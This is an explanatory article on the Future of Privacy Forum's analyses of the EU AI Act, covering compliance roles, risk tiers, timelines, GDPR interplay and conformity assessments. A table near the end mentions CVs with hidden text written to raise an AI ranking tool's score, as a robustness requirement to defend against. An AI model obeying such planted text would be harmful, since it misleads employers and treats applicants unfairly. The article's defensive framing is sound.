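# The Future of Privacy Forum's analyses of the EU AI Act, from the 2021 proposal to implementation

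## The Future of Privacy Forum and the EU AI Act

The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) is a non-profit organisation that works on data protection and AI law, with offices in Washington, Brussels and Singapore. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it came into force on 1 August 2024. FPF started publishing on the Act while it was still a draft. Since then, it has mostly published practical material for organisations that have to comply, including step-by-step guides, timelines, charts and explanatory blog posts.

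### The organisation and its funding

Christopher Wolf, a privacy lawyer, founded the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) in 2008. By 2019, FPF had nearly 30 employees and 170 member companies and was about to open an office in Europe, according to *FPF celebrates tenth anniversary, celebrates milestone* (2019), an article from the IAPP, the professional association for privacy officers. FPF now has more than 230 member companies.

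The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) says on its *About* page that it brings together corporate leaders, academics, civil society, regulators and policymakers. It does include a mix of these groups, though companies are the largest. When FPF launched a Center for Artificial Intelligence in 2024, 18 of the 30 founding members of the center's leadership council worked for companies, among them Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI. The others included academics, a Connecticut state senator and a member of the Italian data protection authority. FPF's *Advisory Board* is similar, with chief privacy officers, law professors and a few campaigners. Its members serve in a personal capacity and need not endorse FPF's positions.

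The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) raises money from companies, foundations and US government grants. In its *2024 Annual Report* (2026), FPF calls itself "membership-focused" and a public voice for "balanced, technology-optimistic policy". The report names the US National Science Foundation and Department of Energy as funders of research on privacy technology, and the Gates Foundation and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative as supporters of work on young people's privacy, but it does not break down revenue by source. FPF's public membership prices are $15,000 for start-ups and non-profits and $35,000 for the level that includes an Advisory Board seat. Companies paying $100,000 or more can consult FPF staff on their internal programmes and product reviews. The corporate supporters listed in its *2021 Annual Report* (2022) include Google, Meta, Microsoft and OneTrust, a compliance-software company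 that later co-published FPF's main guide to the Act.

The Act regulates many of the companies that fund FPF. FPF promises members "independent and objective analysis", and its texts on the Act mostly explain the law, with little open advocacy. If funding does influence FPF's work, it is more likely to affect what FPF chooses to explain, and for whom.

Jules Polonetsky, a former chief privacy officer of AOL and the advertising firm DoubleClick, is FPF's chief executive. Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna, vice president for global privacy since 2021, leads the international work and is FPF's most visible commentator on the Act. Katerina Demetzou, Sebastião Barros Vale and Andreea Serban are among the colleagues who wrote the analyses.

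FPF also provides its members with regular in-depth analyses of legislation such as the Act, according to its AI Act page, but outsiders do not see them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2025 FPF Working Groups* (2025) also lists a monthly newsletter on the EU and "timely snap calls" among the membership benefits. Outsiders can therefore judge only FPF's public analyses, and FPF may have covered topics for members that it did not address publicly.

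### Roles and risk tiers

The Act assigns duties according to a party's role and the system's purpose. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for purely personal activity. The 2021 draft called this party the "user". If a bank buys a credit-scoring tool, the bank is the deployer and the firm that sells the tool under its own name is the provider. Providers have most of the heavy duties. The Act also covers foreign firms that sell AI systems in the EU or whose systems produce output for use there.

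FPF presents the familiar four risk tiers in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The European Union's AI Act* (2025), a short primer from July 2025. The top tier consists of prohibited practices, which Article 5 bans outright. Below it are high-risk systems. These are legal, but their providers must manage risks, control data quality, keep documentation and logs, make human oversight possible and complete a conformity assessment, the process of demonstrating that a system meets the Act's requirements. A system can be high-risk because it belongs to a product that EU safety law already regulates (Annex I), or because it serves one of eight sensitive areas (Annex III):

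- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services such as credit
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- the administration of justice

The third tier, "limited risk", covers chatbots and deepfakes, where people must be able to find out that they are dealing with a machine or with artificial content. Everything else, including spam filters and video games, is "minimal risk" and largely free of obligations.

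The last two names are convenient labels that do not appear in the Act's operative articles. The tiers can also overlap, so a high-risk system that interacts with people is also subject to the transparency duties.

The primer is a usable summary, but several details come from earlier stages of the law. Its link to the Act leads to the 2021 proposal. It describes the Act as banning "government-led" social scoring, a limit that was in the proposal but not in the adopted text. This is the most serious error, because a company relying on the primer alone could conclude that private social scoring is lawful. The primer gives the maximum fine for supplying wrong information as €7.5 million or 1.5% of turnover, but the percentage comes from the 2023 political deal, and the adopted Article 99 sets it at 1%. It also gives the Act's entry into force as 2 August 2024, which is one day late.

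General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, can perform many different tasks, and developers can build them into many systems. They fall outside the tiers, and a separate chapter of the Act covers their providers. The primer lists them in the same table as the tiers, in a row labelled "GPAI system", although it gives the definition of a model. The two are legally distinct. The model's provider must meet the duties in the separate chapter, while an application built on the model falls into a tier according to its use.

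### From proposal to adoption

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, settled its position in December 2022, and the European Parliament followed in June 2023, according to Gibson Dunn's *The EU Agrees on a Path Forward for the AI Act*. Negotiators from the two bodies and the Commission then met in "trilogues", the closed talks in which the EU works out most of its laws. The fifth round lasted three days and ended in a political agreement on 9 December 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act Nearing the Finish Line*. EPIC's *EU Lawmakers Clinch Deal on Landmark Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2023) reports that exceptions for police and national security, especially for live biometric surveillance, were one of the two main obstacles in the final month of negotiations.

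FPF responded publicly to the December deal with a conversation streamed on LinkedIn, in which Zanfir-Fortuna and Vincenzo Tiani, a lawyer and researcher, discussed the agreement and its global impact. In another stream, Zanfir-Fortuna spoke with Dan Nechita, head of cabinet to Dragoș Tudorache, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators. FPF's list of AI Act resources contains no written analysis of the deal.

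In the Future of Privacy Forum's short *FPF Statement on the adoption of the EU AI Act*, Polonetsky wrote that the EU had adopted the Act "today". FPF's annual report dates the Act's passing to March 2024, the month of the Parliament's vote, while the chronology in OneTrust DataGuidance's *EU AI Act* dates final approval to May. Polonetsky expected the Act to play a crucial role in the global debate and warned of a "long and complicated road ahead" to make it work in practice. He added that FPF would pay particular attention to how data protection law interacts with AI rules.

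He singled out only one feature of the Act for praise, its definition of an AI system, which he called "interoperable" with that of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies whose AI principles many governments follow. The term fits because the OECD's revised wording, which DailyAI reproduced, and Article 3(1) of the Act both describe a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can affect its surroundings. The OECD adds in a separate sentence that systems differ in autonomy and in how far they adapt after deployment. The Act includes both points in the definition itself, but says only that a system "may" adapt, so a system that never changes after release can still qualify. Lawyers at White & Case point out that the two definitions are not identical and that the EU version leaves room for "substantial doubt" about where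 ordinary software ends and AI begins, which agreement with the OECD does little to settle.

### The timeline and the governance chart

The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024) charts the stages in which the Act applies. It was issued that July, the month the Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal. The chart gives only months, but the exact days are in *The EU AI Act Timeline* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the authority that supervises the EU's own institutions.

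| Date | What starts under the Act as adopted |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Scope and definitions, the duty to ensure staff have adequate AI literacy, and the bans in Article 5 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models; deadline for member states to designate supervisory authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | General application, including the high-risk rules for Annex III uses; each member state must have a regulatory sandbox, a supervised space for testing AI |
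| 2 August 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex I products; deadline for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |

The chart summarized the adopted law accurately, except that it left out the literacy duty, which FPF's primer does mention. The Digital Omnibus on AI has since postponed the high-risk dates. This amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Jones and Pliauškaitė in *EU AI Act*.

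FPF's timeline also gave 30 April 2025 as the deadline for the technical standards meant to support the high-risk rules. Four months later FPF was already telling readers to expect them only at the end of 2025. That warning appeared in its governance infographic, the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act* (2024), which is the more ambitious of the two charts. It shows who supervises whom, on three levels:

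- At EU level are the Commission and its AI Office, the AI Board of member-state representatives, an advisory forum of stakeholders and a panel of independent scientists.
- At national level, market surveillance authorities investigate AI systems, and notifying authorities approve and monitor the notified bodies, independent organisations that carry out third-party conformity assessments. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can demand documentation on Annex III systems.
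- Providers and deployers make up the third level, the value chain.

Arrows show who appoints, advises or monitors whom. A second panel matches each duty to its article, and a list gives the guidelines, templates and codes that officials still had to produce, with dates.

This infographic is probably the most useful reference among FPF's early pieces, because the Act spreads these bodies over dozens of articles, but condensing them made it inaccurate in places. FPF writes that providers of non-high-risk systems must register in the EU database and document their assessment. Under the adopted Act, that applied only to providers whose system fell within an Annex III area but who judged it not to be high-risk. The maker of a spam filter, for example, had nothing to register. For incidents involving the most powerful models, FPF cites Article 73, which covers high-risk systems, although the infographic's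 second panel correctly cites Article 55.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

FPF's fullest public account of the rules for general-purpose models is about a page of the 2025 primer. Every provider must keep technical documentation covering training, testing and evaluation results, and give companies that build on the model the information they need. Providers must also adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content, using an AI Office template. Those outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

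The Act places further duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it ties to capabilities on a par with those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and the Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk. Providers must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to provoke unwanted behaviour), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack.

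The summary follows Articles 53 to 55 closely, but it omits the exemption for open-source models, whose providers need not supply the two kinds of documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. This omission matters a good deal for developers of open models. The summary also omits the duty to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model reaches the threshold.

With duties this broad, a provider can't be sure how much evaluation is enough. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) explains that the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is meant to provide that guidance while external bodies write the technical standards. Nearly 1,000 stakeholders helped to develop the code, according to Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) divides its content into baseline requirements for all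 providers and safety and security requirements for models with systemic risk. The Act called for a code by May 2025. The final version came out on 10 July, and on 1 August the Commission and the AI Board confirmed it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to the law firm Arendt. Signing is voluntary. The Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Providers that don't sign have to show compliance by other means.

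The adopted Act delayed the Commission's powers to investigate and fine model providers until 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties took effect. As of late 2026, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. FPF's timeline omits this one-year gap, which mattered more to model providers in 2025 than most of the dates it includes.

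FPF appears to have published nothing devoted to the Code. Its resource list of 7 April 2026 includes eight blog posts on prohibited practices, four infographics, two editions of the conformity assessment guide, several pieces on the overlap with data protection law, two recordings and the adoption statement. The only addition since the May 2025 list is the series on prohibited practices. The list is incomplete because it omits the July 2025 primer, but the primer does not mention the Code, which dates from the same month. The two 2024 charts mention the Code only as forthcoming.

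Other non-profits did take positions on the Code. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that the drafters had moved discrimination and privacy harms to a list of optional risks. Privacy is FPF's subject, but FPF has published only a summary of the duties in the part of the Act that bears most directly on companies such as Google, Meta and OpenAI, and no view of the Code that gives those duties detail. Its members may well have received an analysis through the newsletter or a call.

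## How FPF read the draft Act against data protection law in 2022

The GDPR, the EU's main law on the use of personal data, already applied to many AI systems when the Commission proposed the AI Act. In the second half of 2022, while the Parliament and the Council were amending the proposal, FPF published two long blog posts on how the laws would interact. One compared the draft's conformity assessment with the GDPR's data protection impact assessment (DPIA). The other, published in November, drew lessons for the draft from GDPR cases about automated decisions. The draft changed substantially before adoption, so some of FPF's descriptions, though accurate in 2022, don't match the final Act.

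### Conformity assessments and DPIAs

Both assessments deal with "high risk", so a company could easily confuse them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Introduction to the Conformity Assessment under the draft EU AI Act* distinguishes them on five points.

| | DPIA under the GDPR | Conformity assessment under the draft Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Use of personal data that is likely to create a high risk for people, as judged by the controller | A system on the Act's high-risk lists, with or without personal data |
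| Responsible party | The controller, which decides why and how to use the data | Usually the provider |
| Scope | The data processing, its context, necessity and proportionality | The design and development of the system |
| Content | Identify risks, rate their severity and likelihood, choose measures against them | Check fixed requirements on data quality, documentation, logs, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security |
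| Aim | Hold the controller accountable for its decisions about risk | Confirm that the safeguards the law prescribes are in place |

The most important practical difference is that a DPIA requires the controller to identify the risks and decide how to address them, whereas in a conformity assessment the provider checks that the system has the safeguards lawmakers have already chosen. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool therefore can't treat the vendor's conformity assessment as its own DPIA, although FPF suggested that the vendor's findings on data quality and cybersecurity could inform it. The draft required users to draw on the provider's instructions when preparing a DPIA, and Article 26(9) of the adopted Act keeps that requirement.

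FPF wrote that the draft left the responsible party no discretion over whether a system needed a conformity assessment. This was correct in 2022 but is only partly true of the final Act. Article 6(3) exempts a system in an Annex III area from the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions, for example that it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares the ground for a human assessment (European Parliament and Council, 2024). The provider decides whether the exemption applies and must document that decision under Article 6(4). A tool that sorts job applications by date could qualify, but one that ranks the applicants could not, because the exemption never covers profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. Most of the systems in the case law FPF discussed, such as those for credit scoring and managing delivery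 riders, profile people and so remain high-risk.

FPF also correctly expected providers to carry out most conformity assessments internally. Article 43 makes internal assessment the rule for seven of the eight Annex III areas. In the eighth, biometrics, a provider may need a notified body, but only if it has not fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. FPF had reported that Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, wanted more third-party assessment. The final Act added little, although it expanded the biometric area from remote identification to include emotion recognition and some forms of categorisation.

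The third reading is more clearly out of date. FPF quoted the draft's requirement that training, validation and testing data be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", but did not ask whether anyone could meet it. Article 10(3) now requires the data to be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete.

The comparison also lacks the fundamental rights impact assessment, which was not in the Commission's proposal. Article 27 requires public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. The deployer carries out this assessment for a particular use, so it resembles a DPIA far more than a conformity assessment does. Roccia (2026) reports in *A view from Brussels*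 that the Commission and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, were preparing joint guidelines that might let organisations cover both the fundamental rights assessment and the DPIA in one document. Gintarė Pažereckaitė, a legal officer at the EDPB, added that an organisation that needs a fundamental rights assessment most likely needs a DPIA too, but that the reverse isn't necessarily true.

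### Mapping the Act's roles onto the GDPR's

The Future of Privacy Forum's *GDPR and the AI Act interplay*, the November post, examines in more detail who is responsible for what. A vendor that trains a credit-scoring model on past borrowers' data is a provider under the Act and, in FPF's reading, the controller for development, testing and monitoring the product after sale. A bank becomes the controller once it uses the tool on loan applicants. The vendor may then be a processor, for instance if its support staff handle applicants' data on the bank's instructions.

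The draft gave users few duties, but the GDPR made them liable for what happened to personal data in a system that someone else had designed. FPF hoped that the provider's paperwork would help. It said that users could rely on the technical documentation required by Article 11, which describes the system's logic, main design choices and training data. This overstated what users would get, because in both the draft and the adopted Act, providers draw up that documentation for authorities and notified bodies. Users, whom the adopted Act calls deployers, receive the instructions for use under Article 13, which cover less, and a bank that wants the rest has to negotiate for it.

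The Act as adopted does not match its roles to the GDPR's, and Recital 10 leaves the duties of controllers and processors unchanged. FPF's mapping is therefore an inference from GDPR definitions. It is a sound starting point as long as readers keep the qualifiers "likely" and "generally".

FPF asked whether a provider might be a joint controller with its customer, even if it never sees the customer's data, because it must define its system's intended purpose. The EU Court of Justice has since ruled, in *Nacionalinis* (C-683/21), that parties are joint controllers when they each influence why and how data are processed. In *Privacy Laws & Business* (2025), four lawyers at Covington conclude that a vendor and customer who jointly decide on the data, method and objectives may fall under this rule. It remains unsettled whether defining a purpose because the Act requires it is enough to make a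 provider a joint controller.

FPF's broader case for coordinating the two laws was weaker. It argued that they were "bound to work in tandem" partly because both are based on Article 16 of the EU's founding treaty, which protects personal data. But the Act is based mainly on Article 114, the power to regulate the internal market. Recital 3 of the adopted text links Article 16 only to a few rules on police use of biometrics and individual risk assessments, a distinction FPF's earlier post had made in a footnote. There are good practical reasons to coordinate the two laws, but the shared legal basis adds little to the case.

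### Article 22 and the cases FPF used

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people against fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application. The article allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. When a controller relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

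*Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* (2022), from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), collected more than 70 judgments, regulators' decisions and guidance documents on automated decisions. FPF's main finding was that the GDPR protects people well beyond Article 22. According to FPF, the rules that can still apply when a human makes the final decision include the general principles, the need for a legal ground, transparency and access rights, and data protection impact assessments.

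The Italian data protection authority fined the delivery companies Deliveroo and Foodinho, which managed their riders by algorithm, partly because neither had verified that its automated decisions and the data behind them were accurate. FPF pointed out that Article 22 of the GDPR does not explicitly require such checks, and concluded that the Act should explicitly require them of users of high-risk systems.

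The Portuguese authority ruled against a university that monitored students' exams with proctoring software and left the final decision to staff. FPF concluded from this case, and from court cases about Dutch gun applicants and Austrian jobseekers, that giving a person the power to decide is not enough to avoid Article 22. Staff also need clear instructions or training on when to follow the system and when to overrule it. Slides by the Future of Privacy Forum (2022) cite the EDPB's view that "mere token gestures" by humans do not count.

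FPF applied this to Article 14 of the draft, on human oversight. The article required providers to build systems that people could oversee, but it did not require users to oversee them properly. A system could therefore comply with Article 14 and still produce decisions that breach Article 22 of the GDPR. This is probably the most useful point in the post, and it is still correct.

The Dutch SyRI case is a less helpful precedent on automated decisions under the GDPR. The government used SyRI to look for benefits fraud in neighbourhoods with many poor or minority residents, and FPF cited it as a possible case of social scoring, which the draft Act would ban. The District Court of The Hague ruled against the system in 2020, but based its ruling on the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights and left open whether Article 22 of the GDPR applied.

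### What the Court of Justice added

The EU's highest court had not yet interpreted Article 22 when FPF wrote. Its first major ruling on the article, SCHUFA (C-634/21), came in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit bureau that sells lenders a score estimating how likely a person is to repay. Someone whom a lender had turned down asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA withheld the details as trade secrets, according to IAPP's *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*.

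The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender appeared to make the decision and SCHUFA appeared only to supply a number. Otherwise, people would face a gap in their legal protection, because the bureau could say that it decided nothing and the lender could not explain the score.

The ruling supports FPF's warning that Article 22 can apply even when a human is involved at the end of the process. It also makes two other parts of the November post out of date. FPF wrote that courts and authorities had generally not treated predictions and recommendations as fully automated decisions "thus far", which was a fair description in 2022 but is a poor guide now. FPF also described the provider as a processor during deployment, which does not fit a company whose score determines the outcome. SCHUFA held its own data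 and was a controller anyway, so the ruling does not turn every software vendor into a decision-maker, but vendors of scores and rankings should still be careful about calling themselves processors.

After SCHUFA, much depends on how closely people follow an algorithm's output, which organisations can measure. In October 2025, Ylja Remmits of the Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit described some methods at the Brussels Privacy Symposium, an annual conference whose report the Future of Privacy Forum and Brussels Privacy Hub published. An organisation can hide the algorithm's flag from reviewers in some cases, or randomise what they see, and compare the results. It can also count how often reviewers agree with the system. Frequent disagreement is good evidence of independent judgement, while near-total agreement may mean that reviewers are just approving the system's output.

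The Court's Dun & Bradstreet ruling (C-203/22) of February 2025 concerned the explanation that people can demand. A mobile operator had refused someone a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which again claimed trade secrecy. According to the Covington lawyers in Privacy Laws & Business, the Court required an intelligible account of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, and a complex formula is not enough. If trade secrets are involved, the company may have to show them to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

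This largely confirms FPF's reading. FPF had concluded from Austrian and Icelandic decisions on credit and marketing scores that controllers must give everyone general information in advance, but must explain the individual result to a person who makes an access request. The Court left open how detailed the account of "procedure and principles" must be, so the Austrian and Icelandic lists of what to disclose (input variables, their effect on the score, the reason for the result) are still useful.

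### The roundtable and the high-risk list

On 9 November 2022, FPF and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute on data and AI, held a closed-door meeting in Brussels with regulators, companies, civil society groups and representatives of the Parliament. Michelakaki summarised the discussion in *The GDPR and the AI Act Interplay* without naming most speakers.

The experts disagreed most clearly over how the Act should identify high-risk systems. Some wanted to replace the closed lists with general principles and a duty to assess risk, as in the GDPR. They argued that this would make providers more accountable and give enforcers more flexibility. Others defended the lists, arguing that letting providers assess their own risk would most benefit large companies with good lawyers and a financial interest in a low rating. One expert who supported the lists did not want the Commission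 to be in charge of updating them, because it is a political body.

The adopted Act keeps the list of high-risk systems and leaves updates to the Commission. Article 6(3) lets a provider assess a listed system as not high-risk, but no general clause brings in dangerous systems that the list omits. According to the Future of Privacy Forum and Brussels Privacy Hub, Stephan Geering of the education technology company Anthology made much the same complaint at the 2025 symposium. He thought companies would try to avoid the high-risk label, and that systems outside it, such as companion chatbots, face too few safeguards. He would have preferred a general duty on all developers to take measures in proportion to risk.

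In its November post, FPF favoured a longer list, with GDPR cases as a guide to what was missing. The results were mixed:

- **Emotion recognition.** FPF cited a Hungarian bank that analysed the emotions of customers calling its help centre. Annex III now includes emotion recognition based on biometric data, and Article 5 bans it in workplaces and schools, with exceptions.
- **Exam proctoring.** The draft covered the assessment of students. The adopted list also names systems that detect cheating in tests, which fits the Portuguese case.
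- **Tax-fraud detection.** Lawmakers did not add it. Recital 59 says that systems for administrative proceedings by tax authorities should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems.
- **Recommender systems, content moderation and behavioural advertising.** None of these is on the list as such.

The GDPR may partly cover the last group. FPF had said that a social media recommender system could require a DPIA even if the Act did not treat it as high-risk. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) support this for the largest platforms, which will likely have to carry out a DPIA once they identify systemic risks under the Digital Services Act. The guidelines go further than FPF did by accepting that showing someone particular content may be a "decision" under Article 22, notably when the consequences can be serious.

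### Duties for users and providers

FPF's other suggestions were about what the Act should require of users, now called deployers. Lawmakers adopted similar ideas in several places, but not necessarily because of FPF. Participants at the roundtable asked for some of the same changes, and the EU's data protection authorities had been pressing for closer links between the Act and the GDPR since 2021.

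The draft required users who controlled a system's input data to ensure that the data were relevant. After the Deliveroo and Foodinho fines, FPF wanted them to ensure quality and accuracy as well. The European Parliament and Council added only that the data must be "sufficiently representative" (Article 26(4)). A delivery company could still meet that duty with records that have errors about individual riders, and regulators would still rely on the GDPR to fine it.

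The final Act's rules on human oversight are more or less what FPF had proposed. FPF wanted users to inform the people who oversee a system about its limits and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Article 26(2) requires deployers to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. This goes a little further than FPF's wording because it also requires authority, and the authority to overrule a system matters as much as knowing its weaknesses.

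The draft Act did not require anyone to tell people that a high-risk system was involved in a decision about them. FPF drew on a ruling by the Slovak Constitutional Court, which said people should know the existence, scope and impact of automated assessments by the state. Article 26(11) now requires deployers to inform people when an Annex III system makes or assists in decisions about them. This includes systems that only advise a human, which was FPF's concern. The article requires deployers to disclose only that the system is being used. Its purpose and the type of decision are mentioned only in a recital. The Digital Omnibus on AI has postponed the Article 26 duties, including this one.

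Lawmakers did not adopt FPF's most ambitious idea, a general duty on providers to help their customers comply with the GDPR. The GDPR already obliges processors to assist controllers, but a vendor that sells software and never touches the customer's data is not a processor. FPF's proposal would have closed this gap, including for systems outside the high-risk tier. The nearest equivalents in the Act are the instructions for use and a line in Annex V that requires providers of high-risk systems that process personal data to declare that those systems comply with the GDPR. This declaration may reassure a buyer but doesn't help them answer an access request. Lawmakers also did not add to Article 9, on risk management, the factors that FPF had taken from Dutch rulings on Uber and Ola drivers, such as how lasting and how costly a decision's effects are.

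FPF also asked for clearer rules and safeguards for using sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias. It saw a possible legal ground in the GDPR's exception for "substantial public interest", if countering bias qualified. Recital 9 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, states that it does. The new Article 4a mainly extends the permission from providers of high-risk systems to their deployers and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, where strictly necessary and under the same safeguards.

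### Complaints and explanations

FPF saw a gap in redress under the GDPR. People have no right under it to demand human intervention or contest a decision when Article 22 does not apply, and they have no GDPR rights at all if a system uses no personal data. FPF suggested that the Act could help in both situations.

Article 85 lets anyone who believes someone has infringed the Act complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but the article gives the complainant no right to a particular outcome. Some speakers at the roundtable had asked for more remedies, including class actions.

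Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, except in critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Covington lawyers in Privacy Laws & Business call this narrower than the GDPR's right of access, and in most respects it is, since it covers only high-risk systems and applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. It is broader in one respect, because the decision need not be solely automated. A jobseeker whom a human recruiter rejects on the basis of a ranking tool could use Article 86 even if the GDPR's Article 22 did not apply.

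The Future of Privacy Forum and Brussels Privacy Hub report that participants in a workshop at the 2025 symposium, led by the law professor Gianclaudio Malgieri, thought the right "powerful but powerless", objecting that it is not really connected to a right to contest the decision. The criticism is fair. The Act filled only half of the gap FPF had identified, because the rejected jobseeker can learn what part the ranking tool played but cannot demand under the Act that someone reconsider the decision.

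The courts have not yet settled how much Article 86 requires. In *Yettel Bulgaria* (C-806/24), a case about automatically generated phone bills that was pending in October 2025, a Bulgarian court asked whether consumers can use the article to demand an explanation of the billing algorithm, and whether judges can order the company to produce the source code. The Commission's separate Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would reword Article 22. Pliauškaitė reported in *Notes from the IAPP Europe* on 3 December 2026 that the proposal was still going through the legislative process.

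## The conformity assessment guide and the delay of the high-risk rules

FPF's main guide to the Act covers conformity assessments. FPF and OneTrust published it in November 2023, while the Parliament and the Council were still negotiating, and revised it in April 2025 to match the adopted text.

OneTrust has a commercial interest in the subject because companies that find the procedure daunting may buy its compliance software. The 2023 edition ends with an invitation to request a demo, and the 2025 edition with a description of OneTrust's platform. The rest of each edition explains the law and recommends no product.

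### What changed between the editions

Demetzou and Rovilos (2023) had to work from two drafts of the Act when they wrote *Conformity Assessments Under the proposed EU AI Act*. They set out both versions where the Council and the Parliament disagreed, for instance on the definition of an AI system. In its announcement, *FPF and OneTrust Release Collaboration on Conformity Assessments*, the Future of Privacy Forum told readers to expect a final text by the end of 2023 and application in late 2025. The late 2025 date was too early for the high-risk rules even under the original timetable.

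*Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025) replaced the competing drafts with the adopted articles. It also added the exclusions from the Act's scope, the 13 elements of a quality management system and the overlap with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. It kept the same four steps: determining whether a system needs an assessment, when it is needed, who carries it out, and against which requirements.

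### The four steps for a recruitment tool

Suppose a software firm builds a tool that reads CVs and ranks the applicants, and sells it to employers under its own name. The first step is to answer three questions. The tool is an AI system, because it infers from the CVs how to produce a ranking. It falls within a high-risk area, because Annex III covers recruitment. The firm is the provider, so it is responsible for the assessment.

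The guide's most serious error is probably an omission that could mislead the firm on the second question. Serban and colleagues list the four conditions for the Article 6(3) exemption from the high-risk tier, but they leave out the sentence that denies the exemption to systems that profile people, as this tool does. The law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III* reproduces that sentence. A firm relying on the guide alone might claim the exemption because recruiters make the final choice, and then sell the tool without an assessment.

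An employer that buys the tool is normally a deployer, but under Article 25 it becomes a provider if it puts its own name on the tool, modifies it substantially, or changes the purpose of another system so that that system becomes high-risk. An employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants may therefore have to carry out the assessment itself.

The second step is to establish when the assessment is due. The firm must finish it before first selling the tool or putting it into service, and must repeat it after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the firm did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the tool's intended purpose. The firm needs no new assessment if the tool keeps learning from recruiters' choices within limits that the firm assessed and documented at the start, but it does need one if it later offers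 the tool for deciding whom to dismiss.

In the third step, the firm finds that it can do the work itself. Annex VI calls this "internal control" and requires three checks:

- The firm's quality management system, meaning its written procedures for design, testing, data, incidents and staff responsibilities, complies with Article 17.
- The technical documentation shows that the tool meets the requirements in Articles 9 to 15.
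- The way the firm designed the tool, and the way it will monitor it after sale, match that documentation.

The fourth step is the substance of the assessment. In the table below, the middle column summarizes the requirements as Serban and colleagues describe them, and the right column applies them to the example.

| Requirement | What the provider must do | The CV-ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Identify known and foreseeable risks, including from misuse, reduce them, and test against measures set in advance | Check whether the tool ranks women or older people lower, and plan for recruiters who reject everyone below a cut-off unread |
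| Data governance (Article 10) | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and look for bias and gaps | Check that the training CVs reflect the jobs and countries in which employers will use the tool |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Describe the system, its development, its testing and its risk management | Explain how the tool produces a ranking and how the firm tested it |
| Record-keeping (Article 12) | Build in automatic logs | Log each ranking, and keep the logs for at least six months |
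| Transparency (Article 13) | Give deployers clear instructions, with accuracy levels and known limits | Tell employers for which jobs the ranking is less reliable |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Enable people to understand, override and stop the system | Let recruiters see why someone ranks low and change the order |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Reach an appropriate level of each, and resist errors and attacks | Withstand CVs with hidden text written to raise their rank |

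If the tool passes, the firm signs an EU declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking, also used on toys and medical devices. It must keep the declaration and the technical documentation available to the authorities for 10 years after the tool goes on the market. The minimum retention period for the logs is much shorter, and since they will often contain applicants' personal data, the GDPR also limits how long the firm may keep them. The firm must monitor the tool in use, and correct, withdraw or recall it if it stops complying.

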